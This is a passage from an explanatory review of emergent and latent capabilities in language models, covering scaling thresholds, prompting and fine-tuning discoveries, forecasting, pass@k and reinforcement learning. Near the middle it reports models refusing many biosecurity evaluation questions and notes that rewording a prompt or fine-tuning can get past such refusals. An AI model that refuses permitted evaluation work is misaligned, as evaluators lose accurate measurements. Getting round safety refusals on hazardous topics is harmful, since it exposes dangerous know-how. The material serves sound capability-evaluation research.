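This is good evidence for a threshold but not for a sudden jump, because performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. Du and colleagues scored the mathematics problems by exact match and did not try continuous measures on them. Like the constants in Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the figure of 2.2 is specific to the text and tokens used, so another developer couldn't just watch for the same number.

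### Differences between training runs

Most scaling studies train one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from chance. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds.

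In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. The first very successful runs appeared at three layers, when most runs still failed. But the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success, so a researcher who trained only one model per size could easily have seen a jump.

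The split also remained under a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. This suggests that a better scoring rule would not always smooth out the results. It also suggests that we shouldn't say an ability appears at a particular size, since two models of that size can differ completely.

Repeating the experiment with large models would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did 80 runs for each mixture, each with a different random seed. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group that scored near 0% and a group that scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher in every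 run.

Guessing gives 25%, so much of this split is between models that answer with a valid letter and models that don't. That makes it weak evidence of sudden gains in knowledge. Learning the multiple-choice format may also partly explain Du and colleagues' threshold. It can't fully explain it, because their models improved smoothly on a reading test with a similar format, and the mathematics problems weren't multiple-choice.

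It is less clear how much luck matters in ordinary pretraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of training runs in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages regardless of the random seed, although a few runs differed substantially.

### A mechanism behind some jumps

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the models. They gave simple prompts to models from Pythia, an open family whose developers saved copies throughout training. They tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. One prompt contains a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million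 learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied from seed to seed.

Baherwani and colleagues tracked a continuous measure, the probability of the right token. It stayed very low for a long stretch of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of the 143,000-step run, copies were saved every 1,000 steps.

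The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes the current one. A model has many attention heads that do this in parallel. Before the jump, two of the heads involved in the number task weighted the earlier tokens almost equally. Afterwards, one put most of its weight on the preceding token and the other on the number to copy.

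To test whether this change caused the improvement, the researchers took the version of the model saved just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the version saved just after. This recovered most of the gain. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion. When researchers modified one-layer models so that a similar copying mechanism could form, the models became able to learn from their prompts, which one-layer models otherwise never do.

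Baherwani and colleagues also trained models on artificial tasks where they knew the correct attention pattern. In one task, the models went longer without progress when the inputs were longer, and with the longest inputs they learned nothing in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed attention towards the correct pattern, the models started learning almost immediately, so finding the pattern seems to be the hard part. The researchers suspect that larger models find it sooner partly because each extra attention head is another chance to find it.

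These are elementary tasks, and all the models had fewer than a billion parameters. The main tests also used single prompts. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than the result for any one of them. Pretraining loss may fall so smoothly for a similar reason, since it could be an average over a huge number of small skills, each learned abruptly but at a different time.

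### Sudden, unpredictable or real

Whether a change looks sudden depends on what one plots it against. Wei and colleagues found steep rises with model size, but the sizes they compared were far apart. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation accounts well for the steepness in GPT-3's arithmetic. Baherwani and colleagues have the best evidence of an abrupt change, but that change occurred during the training of one model, on one prompt. None of this work shows that a broad ability such as legal reasoning appears all at once.

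Wei and colleagues were right that extending a flat curve gives no warning of a later jump in ability. A finer measure can give some warning, but Schaeffer and colleagues chose theirs after seeing where the jumps were. Du and colleagues show that loss predicts performance well once the threshold is known, which is less useful to a developer who hasn't reached it. Near such a threshold, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the best available forecast may be a probability of success. Researchers have forecast some abilities by fine-tuning smaller models, but Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs comes from looking back at finished training runs.

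Researchers agree that large models could do useful arithmetic when small ones couldn't, but they disagree about whether the models also changed in kind. Du and colleagues' thresholds and Zhao and colleagues' split results suggest that some did, but don't identify what changed. The copying task comes closest to meeting the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, because a few attention patterns explain the ability and transferring them largely reproduces it. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating each claim of emergence as a hypothesis, since a scoring threshold and a new internal mechanism can produce similar curves.

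### When the whole answer has to be right

All-or-nothing scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues blame for the jumps, often reflects what people need from a model's answer. A nurse can't use an infusion rate with one wrong digit, and a lawyer can't file a citation with the wrong volume number. Per-token accuracy, which improves smoothly, is useful to a developer forecasting the next model, but a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 makes almost no difference to the nurse.

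If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of tokens right still gets about 10% of ten-token answers wrong. To get 99% of those answers right, it would need to get about 99.9% of tokens right. A model that gets 95% of tokens right would have to cut its per-token error rate by a factor of about 50 to reach that level.

Exact match can be too strict for ordinary prose, because the same correct advice can be worded in many ways. But most medical and legal documents contain items that must all be right, such as a drug, its dose and how often to take it. If a hospital discharge summary has 20 such items and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of its summaries will contain at least one error.

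Smooth underlying progress can also make a model's usefulness change quickly. In the ten-token example, a user might give up on a model that is right 11% of the time, and later find that its successor is right 60% of the time. That improvement might well persuade the user to start relying on the answers, even though four in ten are still wrong.

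## Abilities found only after training

Scaling studies track tasks that researchers have already chosen, but people discovered many abilities of foundation models less systematically. After a developer had trained a model on broad data, somebody tried a new prompt or a little further training and found that the model could do something its developer had not tested. Researchers often call such an ability latent, meaning that the model already had it but did not normally show it, though further training can also supply part of the ability.

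### Discoveries made by prompting

Before GPT-3, getting a language model to do a new task well usually meant fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 could do some tasks from a prompt alone, but it got only 4% right on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, thought this ability might improve with scale because the loss did, and they trained GPT-3 to test the idea. How well GPT-3 learned from its prompt was a surprise, but Bommasani and colleagues went too far when they later wrote that nobody had anticipated the ability. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that more parameters and data had been enough to achieve this.

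Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 no examples of a task, one example, or as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last figure was a record among models that couldn't look anything up, including fine-tuned ones. GPT-3 could evidently use most of this knowledge without examples. It still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

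Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples in the prompt taught GPT-3 a task or only helped it recognize one it had learned in pretraining. They also checked whether test questions had appeared in the pretraining data, because a model can answer correctly from memory without having the ability being tested. The overlap made little difference on most datasets, and they flagged or withheld the few results it might have inflated.

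OpenAI discovered other abilities by accident. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes a news report of a talk by Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research. During training, the company noticed that GPT-3 could handle Italian and write Python. After release, it learned from a user's tweet that the model could make websites in JavaScript. Amodei said that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. He worried that someone could unknowingly build a model that was very good at cyberattacks.

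Step-by-step prompting took longer to find. Language models were poor at questions needing several steps of reasoning, and making them larger had not solved this. In early 2022 researchers got much better results with chain-of-thought prompting. As *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the original form of this method puts solved examples, with their intermediate steps, into the prompt. A few months later Kojima and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that a single sentence in the prompt could produce much of the same improvement.

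"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Beginning the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" raised its accuracy on MultiArith, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%, and on the harder GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. "Let's think" by itself gave 57.5% on MultiArith, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic, so it can't have taught the model any. It gets the model to write down intermediate results, which then become part of the text from which it predicts the answer. A tester who used only the ordinary prompt would have correctly measured the model's accuracy with that prompt but badly underestimated what the model could do.

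### Discoveries made by fine-tuning

GPT-3 could write simple Python programs, although OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically to do so. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes OpenAI's follow-up, Codex, a GPT model with up to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 159 gigabytes of Python code. Its developers wrote 164 new problems and counted a program as correct only if it passed automatic tests. GPT-3 solved none of the problems, while Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt at each.

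Codex is a weak example of an ability latent in GPT-3, because most of Codex's programming skill came from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning covered 100 billion tokens, a third as many as GPT-3's pretraining. The developers also found that starting from a pretrained GPT model made training faster but gave no better final result than starting from random parameters.

InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), is better evidence of a latent ability. GPT-3 often failed to do what a user wanted, and making models larger didn't reliably fix this. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models on about 13,000 prompts with good answers, then used reinforcement learning based on human preferences. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175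 billion. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computation used in pretraining. InstructGPT could also follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although the fine-tuning data contained very little of either. These abilities are hard to explain unless the model had already learned the languages and the code in pretraining.

Google found something similar in medicine. The best earlier score on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, was about 50%, from a model trained on biomedical text. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal and colleagues, 2022, published in *Nature* in 2023) reported that Flan-PaLM, a general model tuned to follow instructions, scored 67.6% with suitable prompting. However, clinicians judged only 61.9% of its longer answers to patients' questions to be in line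 with scientific consensus.

The researchers then kept the model's parameters fixed and used a few dozen examples from clinicians to train only a short string of numbers that the model processes before each question. They called the result Med-PaLM. Clinicians judged 92.6% of its answers to be in line with consensus, against 92.9% of answers written by other clinicians. A few dozen examples can't contain much medicine, so they must mainly have changed how the model used what it had already learned. The comparison covered only 140 questions and a small panel of judges, and patients need more from an answer than agreement with consensus.

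### A thousand worked solutions

By early 2025 the strongest reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, wrote long chains of reasoning before answering, which OpenAI attributed to large-scale reinforcement learning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues tested a much cheaper method in *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025). They collected 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. A Google model supplied the reasoning and answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on these examples for 26 minutes using 16 processors.

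The models were tested on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition with 30 problems across two papers. The Qwen model solved 27% before fine-tuning and 50% after. The fine-tuned model reached 57% when the researchers added the word "Wait" where its reasoning would have ended, which made it continue. Training on all 59,000 questions instead of the selected 1,000 gave 53%, only one more problem. Training on a random 1,000 gave 37%, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered, though with 30 problems these differences are rough.

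*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, discusses such "sample-efficient reasoning" under the heading "pretraining as the foundation of capability". It also describes teaching a pretrained model new knowledge from a small collection of documents as highly data-inefficient. That contrast supports the idea that training on the 1,000 solutions mostly drew on mathematics the model had already learned. The solutions may also have taught it a new way of working, and researchers still dispute how far further training creates abilities.

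### Proteins from a general-purpose model

Until recently, protein design relied on specialized models. OpenAI had built one, GPT-4b micro, for a project with Retro Biosciences. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code.

In the main laboratory experiment, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and marked where a new protein should attach. GPT-6.2 wrote programs that designed the shapes of small proteins to fit those sites. A specialized model called SolubleMPNN supplied amino acid sequences meant to fold into those shapes. Other specialized models selected the candidates, and the company Onava made 322 of them and tested whether they bound to their targets.

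Thirty-five of the proteins GPT designed, or 10.9%, showed a binding signal. *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026) reports that 18 of the 35 were for a single target, IL-17A. PD-L1, a protein that some cancers use to evade the immune system, had five, and the hardest target had one. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported a rate of 19% for five targets, including IL-7Rα, which OpenAI also used, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its rate was lower, but pointed out that such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter the designs beforehand and what they count as binding.

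The filtering also makes it hard to say how much of the 10.9% is due to GPT-6.2. The figure measures the whole process, in which specialized models wrote every sequence and chose which designs reached the laboratory. Isolating GPT-6.2's contribution would require putting shapes from other sources through the same process and comparing the results. The result does show that GPT-6.2 can design shapes good enough for the specialized models to finish.

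A further experiment tested sequences that GPT-6.2 wrote itself, by rewriting small proteins already known to bind. Of its designs, 75 of 88 for the target MDM2 still bound, as did 26 of 42 for VEGF-A and 8 of 59 for PD-1. Most of these rates are far higher than the earlier ones, but the model started from working proteins. The changes were substantial in the two more successful cases, with a median difference from the original sequence of 43% for MDM2 and 50% for VEGF-A, against 15% for PD-1, according to 凤凰网.

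OpenAI also reported that an unreleased model beat RFdiffusion on MotifBench, a computational test of building proteins around a required structural feature, by 43.7% to 27.8%. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. But when OpenAI described GPT-4b micro, it wrote that computer-based evaluations of protein models are often of limited value, because better scores may not make a model more useful in the real world. The new report also warns that memorization may have affected some benchmarks, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). Binding is an early step towards a drug, and the laboratory work did not establish that the proteins are stable, safe or biologically active.

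Anthropic had published a similar-sounding result three months earlier. Its model Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, with success rates of roughly 22% to 35%. Horsman (2026) explains in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude did this by running RFdiffusion3 and many other specialized programs. Its prompt contained about 30,000 tokens of advice on which tools to use, which scores to trust and what tends to go wrong. A headline could describe either company's work as showing that a model "can design proteins," but Claude showed that it could run a design project with expert guidance and tools, whereas OpenAI was testing whether a general model could do some of the design itself.

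### Forecasting an ability by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also show that an ability will appear in later models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) considered tasks on which all existing models score at about chance when prompted with a few examples. They tried to predict how much better a model would have to be to beat chance.

Snell and colleagues used copies saved during the training of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The weaker copies scored close to chance when prompted, but some did better after being fine-tuned on the task. With more fine-tuning examples, even weaker copies started to improve. The researchers describe this as fine-tuning moving the point of emergence towards weaker models.

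Like Du and colleagues, they measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss, *L*. They described performance on a task with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

Perf(L) = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here *B* is the score at the level of guessing, *E* is the loss at which scores begin to rise, and *A* is how fast they rise as the loss falls below *E*. A second formula, which they call the emergence law, describes how fine-tuning moves that point:

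E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

- *D* is the number of examples used for fine-tuning.
- *E(D)* is the pretraining loss at which models fine-tuned on *D* examples start to beat guessing. A higher value means that weaker models can do it.
- *k* sets how far additional examples move this point.
- *α* sets how the effect of additional examples changes as their number grows.
- *C* is the baseline. Because log 1 is zero, it is the value of *E* for a single example, provided *α* is positive.

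The researchers fine-tune models on different amounts of data and find the values of *A*, *B*, *k*, *α* and *C* that best fit all the scores together. They then set *D* to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, and the formula gives the loss at which prompting alone should start to work.

As an invented example, suppose the fit gave *k* = 0.05, *α* = 1 and *C* = 1.80, using natural logarithms. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples would start to improve at a loss of 2.23, those fine-tuned on 500 at 2.11, and those prompted with five examples at 1.88. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.0 could observe the first two points and use them to predict the third.

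This last step treats five examples in a prompt as if they were five examples used for fine-tuning, more for convenience than for any theoretical reason. This doesn't seem to do much harm, since the forecasts changed little when Snell and colleagues tried other small values of *D*.

To test the law, they fitted it only to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against the two larger models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They then left out the later copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. The table compares the training computation for the strongest copy used in a successful forecast with that for the first copy that beat chance when prompted.

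| Benchmark | What it tests | How far ahead, in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday common sense | 1.9 times |

These are useful leads, though the standard for success was fairly loose. A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss, and loss falls slowly as models grow. By Snell and colleagues' own conversion for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, lowering the loss by 0.15 would require going from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 corresponds to nearly a threefold error in model size. Many of their forecasts were closer than that, but on GSM8K one forecast failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise.

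The LLaMA 2 figures come from a forecast on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. When prompted, even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of them. Fine-tuning shifted the point of emergence here too, and the researchers predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to solve APPS problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no model that large to test the prediction.

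Snell and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. Its fourfold lead is far short of the thousandfold lead OpenAI reported for GPT-4, although OpenAI's forecast was for tasks on which smaller models already did better than chance. All the models they tested were similar in design, so the law may not hold for models with another architecture or training method. Fine-tuning on one task may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. They don't know why fine-tuning moves the point. It might speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced, or bring out an ability the model already had.

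A more basic limit is that someone has to pick the task and collect examples of it. OpenAI could have used an emergence law to forecast progress on programming, but only after someone had thought to test GPT-3 on it.

### Why discovery lags behind training

The search for what a model can do has no natural end after pretraining, and even a narrow search is too large to complete. There are about 990 trillion ways to choose five of 1,000 solved examples and put them in order in a prompt. The number of ways to pick 1,000 training examples from 59,000, as s1 did, has about 2,200 digits. Most of these choices would presumably give similar results, but testers can't assume so, because one short sentence had a large effect on GPT-3's arithmetic.

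Developers also can't list every task in advance. OpenAI's staff could have tested GPT-3 on JavaScript in minutes, but a user thought of it first. ChatGPT's users try far more tasks than any team of testers could. So users are good at finding abilities, including dangerous ones, but they find them after release. The 2021 workshop report counts continual probing of a model for bias, misuse and safety problems as part of building it.

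Some abilities depend on tools or methods that don't exist when training ends. Researchers worked out chain-of-thought prompting, for example, long after OpenAI had finished GPT-3. Other abilities are expensive to check. Horsman puts the computing for Claude's protein project at 12,500 processor-hours and estimates that the laboratory tests cost at least another $100,000. A developer can't run such a project for every field in which its model might be useful.

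### What a success or a failure shows

Because testers can't try every prompt, a model's failure is weaker evidence about its abilities than a success. A success shows that the model can solve the problem with that prompt, but after a failure, another prompt might still work. Marcus and Davis showed that GPT-3 could give a badly wrong response to a prompt about a glass of juice. This was good evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable, but much weaker evidence that no prompt could have got a sensible answer from it.

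A model's success on a test still needs checking. The model may have guessed correctly if the test was multiple-choice. It may also have memorized the answers to a published benchmark, which is why Brown and colleagues looked for test questions in their training data. The explanation that is hardest to rule out is that the model had help. Codex learned much of its programming from its fine-tuning data, and GPT-6.2 had a tool, SolubleMPNN. In such cases, credit for the success belongs to the model together with the training or tools it received.

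A model can score low for reasons that have little to do with its ability. The biosecurity organization SecureBio found that two models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused to answer between 35% and 90% of the questions in its tests of pathology and molecular biology. On the questions they did answer, they scored higher than a newer model that SecureBio was evaluating. Counting each refusal as a wrong answer would have made them look far less knowledgeable than they were. Scores that leave out refusals are uncertain too, since the questions a model answers may be easier than the rest. Refusals also offer limited reassurance about a dangerous ability, because a different prompt or some fine-tuning might get the model to answer.

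If skilled testers have tried many prompts, given a model suitable tools and fine-tuned it on the task, and it still performs at chance, the ability is probably absent or very hard to reach. Fine-tuning is an especially informative part of such a test because Snell and colleagues found that it brought out abilities in models that had shown none when prompted. Failure on a single prompt at the default settings is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent.

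In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it measures capabilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort, "to get an upper bound". OpenAI is right to use the highest setting, but the result is an upper bound only for the prompts and tools its testers tried. A better prompt might raise the score, so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. For safety evaluations on topics such as mental health, OpenAI uses the lowest reasoning settings, because they account for the vast majority of use. A hospital choosing an assistant would want results at the setting its staff will use, even if the model is capable of more.

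## Whether further training reveals abilities or creates them

When fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (RL) improves a model's score, the training may have brought out an ability the model already had, or it may have added one. The difference matters for safety, because a better prompt may be enough to bring out a dangerous ability the model already has, and for cost, because a missing medical skill has to come from new data. Researchers have debated this mostly in the case of RL, because it can improve a model using only scores for the model's own answers.

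### Ability, performance and learnability

Observed performance is how often a model succeeds under particular conditions, such as a given prompt, temperature and number of attempts. Step-by-step prompting greatly improved GPT-3's performance at arithmetic without changing its parameters, so it seems wrong to say that the model gained an ability.

Philosophers have long analysed human ability as what a person would succeed at if she tried. On this analysis, a sleeping violinist can still play the violin. Language models don't obviously try to do anything, but a behavioural test can stand in for trying. An output counts as an attempt at a task if it changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording changes.

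Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer "12 mg" to every question, then asks for the dose for a 6-kilogram child at 2 mg per kilogram. The answer is right, but it would still be "12 mg" for an 8-kilogram child, so it doesn't show that the model can calculate doses. Changing the figures also exposes a model that has memorized a benchmark, because its answers go wrong. On this account, a model has an ability if its attempts reliably succeed under some conditions. Training a chatbot to refuse questions about explosives makes attempts rarer, but the answers may be just as good when a user gets around the refusal.

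This gives a more exact definition of latent capability. A model has a latent capability for a task if:

1. it usually fails at the task under ordinary conditions;
2. within a stated budget of prompting, sampling or light training, it succeeds much more often than guessing would;
3. its successes depend on the content of the task; and
4. whatever brings them out does not supply the missing knowledge or method.

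The fourth condition separates latent capability from learnability, which is a much weaker property. The Codex experiments showed that a network with random parameters can learn to program from enough Python code. Such a network has no latent programming ability before training, because all of its skill comes from the data.

Light training is hard to classify. A fine-tuned model is strictly a different model, so its success is only indirect evidence about the original model's abilities. The evidence is stronger when the training was short and contained little of the skill in question, as with Med-PaLM's few dozen examples, but nobody has settled how many examples would be too many.

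### Success over many attempts

Repeated sampling avoids that problem because it leaves the model unchanged. Researchers measure its effect with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 4% chance of failing 64 times in a row (0.95^64), so its pass@64 is about 96%.

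In practice testers don't know *p*. They generate *n* answers, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and estimate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* answers that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct. There are 120 ways to choose three answers, and 56 of them include only wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the first formula would give 49%, and that method underestimates pass@k on average.

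A benchmark score based on single attempts is an average over many problems, so it hides how the successes are spread. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on a single attempt, and another has a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 5%. With 64 attempts at each problem, the first would solve about 96% of them, while the second could solve no more than 50%.

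A high pass@k can also come from guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses have a 99% chance of including the right answer. Numerical answers make guessing harder but don't rule it out. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer for about 64% of problems.

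A high pass@k is also of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer can run 64 programs against automatic tests and keep one that passes, but a patient given 64 different explanations of a symptom has no similar way to find the right one.

### The argument that reinforcement learning only reweights

In games such as Go, RL has led programs to strategies that nobody taught them, and many researchers supposed that it did the same for language models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and argued as follows:

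1. If a model can solve a problem, a correct solution should turn up within a large but affordable number of attempts.
2. Given enough attempts, models solve at least as many problems before RL as after it.
3. The earlier models' successes come mostly from valid reasoning and not from lucky guesses.
4. Almost all the problems a model solves after RL are ones it could already solve.
5. The solutions it writes after RL are ones it was already likely to write.
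6. So RL makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

The evidence for the second premise is broad. The trained models did much better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and tested copies saved during training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

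| | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 450 training steps, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve a new problem on the first attempt, but it could solve fewer new problems when given 256 attempts at each, partly because its answers had become less varied. When the researchers raised the temperature of an RL-trained model to restore variety, it still did worse than its base model.

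For the third premise, they read solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right. On AIME, it had one for five of six, excluding an unclear case. They found a similar pattern in the 18 of 30 AIME problems left after removing those the model could occasionally answer without any working. The programming results also looked the same, and a program rarely passes a set of tests by luck, so guessing is unlikely to explain the overall finding.

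The evidence also supports the fourth premise well. On AIME, the RL-trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. In one batch of programming problems, the version before RL solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

The fifth premise has much weaker support. Yue and colleagues used the trained model to generate answers to two AIME problems, then measured how well the base model predicted those answers, using perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token). The base model predicted them as well as it predicted its own more typical answers. But two problems are a very small sample, and an average can hide a decisive step. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token that the base model would choose once in a million times raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

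The first premise depends on how many attempts count as practical. A model that fails 256 times might succeed within 10,000 attempts, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually contain a correct solution. Most of their tests used at most about a thousand attempts per problem, which is feasible for a laboratory but far more than an ordinary user would make.

A plausible reason for the pattern they found is that RL can reward only the answers a model generates. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and generates eight answers at a time, the chance that any of the eight is right is less than 1%, so RL will rarely have a success to reward. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions doesn't have this limit. Yue and colleagues found that it raised a model's results well above the base model's, even when both were allowed many attempts.

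Their conclusion covers RL as researchers had applied it to open models by 2025. They suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might still produce new ways of reasoning.

### What changes inside a small model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues looked for the effects of RL inside models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They trained one autoencoder on activity from 13 copies of a model, saved from the start of RL to the end, so they could follow the same feature throughout.

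About ten features accounted for most of the change, which was largest near the model's output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the symbols that set off mathematics. Those that weakened responded to the people, objects and units in a problem.

Much of the improvement was in how the model formatted its answers. The reward required a correct answer inside a particular marker. Scored that way, RL raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 5.0% to 17.5%. When the researchers ignored the marker, the score rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. In one problem, both versions did essentially the same arithmetic and reached the answer 7, but only the trained version put it inside the marker. The researchers could get about the same scores without RL by strengthening the formatting features in the original model.

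They then took a related mathematics model and picked out 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong before RL and right afterwards, at temperature zero. When they sampled the earlier version 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. This agrees with Yue and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the earlier version solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts on average, and four attempts were enough to solve 60% of them. The result shows that RL made fairly common successes more common, but not what RL does for problems that a model almost never solves.

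Adding solved examples to the prompt seems to help nearly as much as RL on easy problems, but much less on hard ones. Examples raised the untrained model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the 76.0% that RL gave without examples. On the harder MATH-500 problems, examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL reached 61.4%.

Another 2,000 steps of training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy, with formatting ignored, from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du, Tang and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. But they measured accuracy on single attempts, so training may only have raised the probability of correct answers the model could already produce. To rule that out, they would have to show that the earlier version fails on the newly solved problems even when sampled many times.

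Another of their experiments is harder to explain as reweighting alone. They found a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic, and removing them cut its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%. Activating the same features in the untrained model recovered only 6 of the about 34 points gained through training. These features stay active throughout a solution in the trained model but fade in the untrained one. RL may therefore have taught the model to sustain a calculation it could already begin.

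Du, Tang and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 project whose researchers reported that prolonged RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve. In Yue and colleagues' 450-step run, longer training narrowed that range. The length of training evidently doesn't determine the outcome by itself, and the choice of problems and training method probably matters too.

### Learning to combine skills

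Artificial tasks allow a cleaner test, because researchers control what a model has learned before RL begins. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught models separate functions but withheld problems that required applying one function to the result of another. The models then learned to combine the functions through RL.

Qu (2026) uses a similar task in *Primitives and Paths*. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end. Operation G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134, and G then gives 12134. A model can perform each operation perfectly and still fail when it has to do one after the other.

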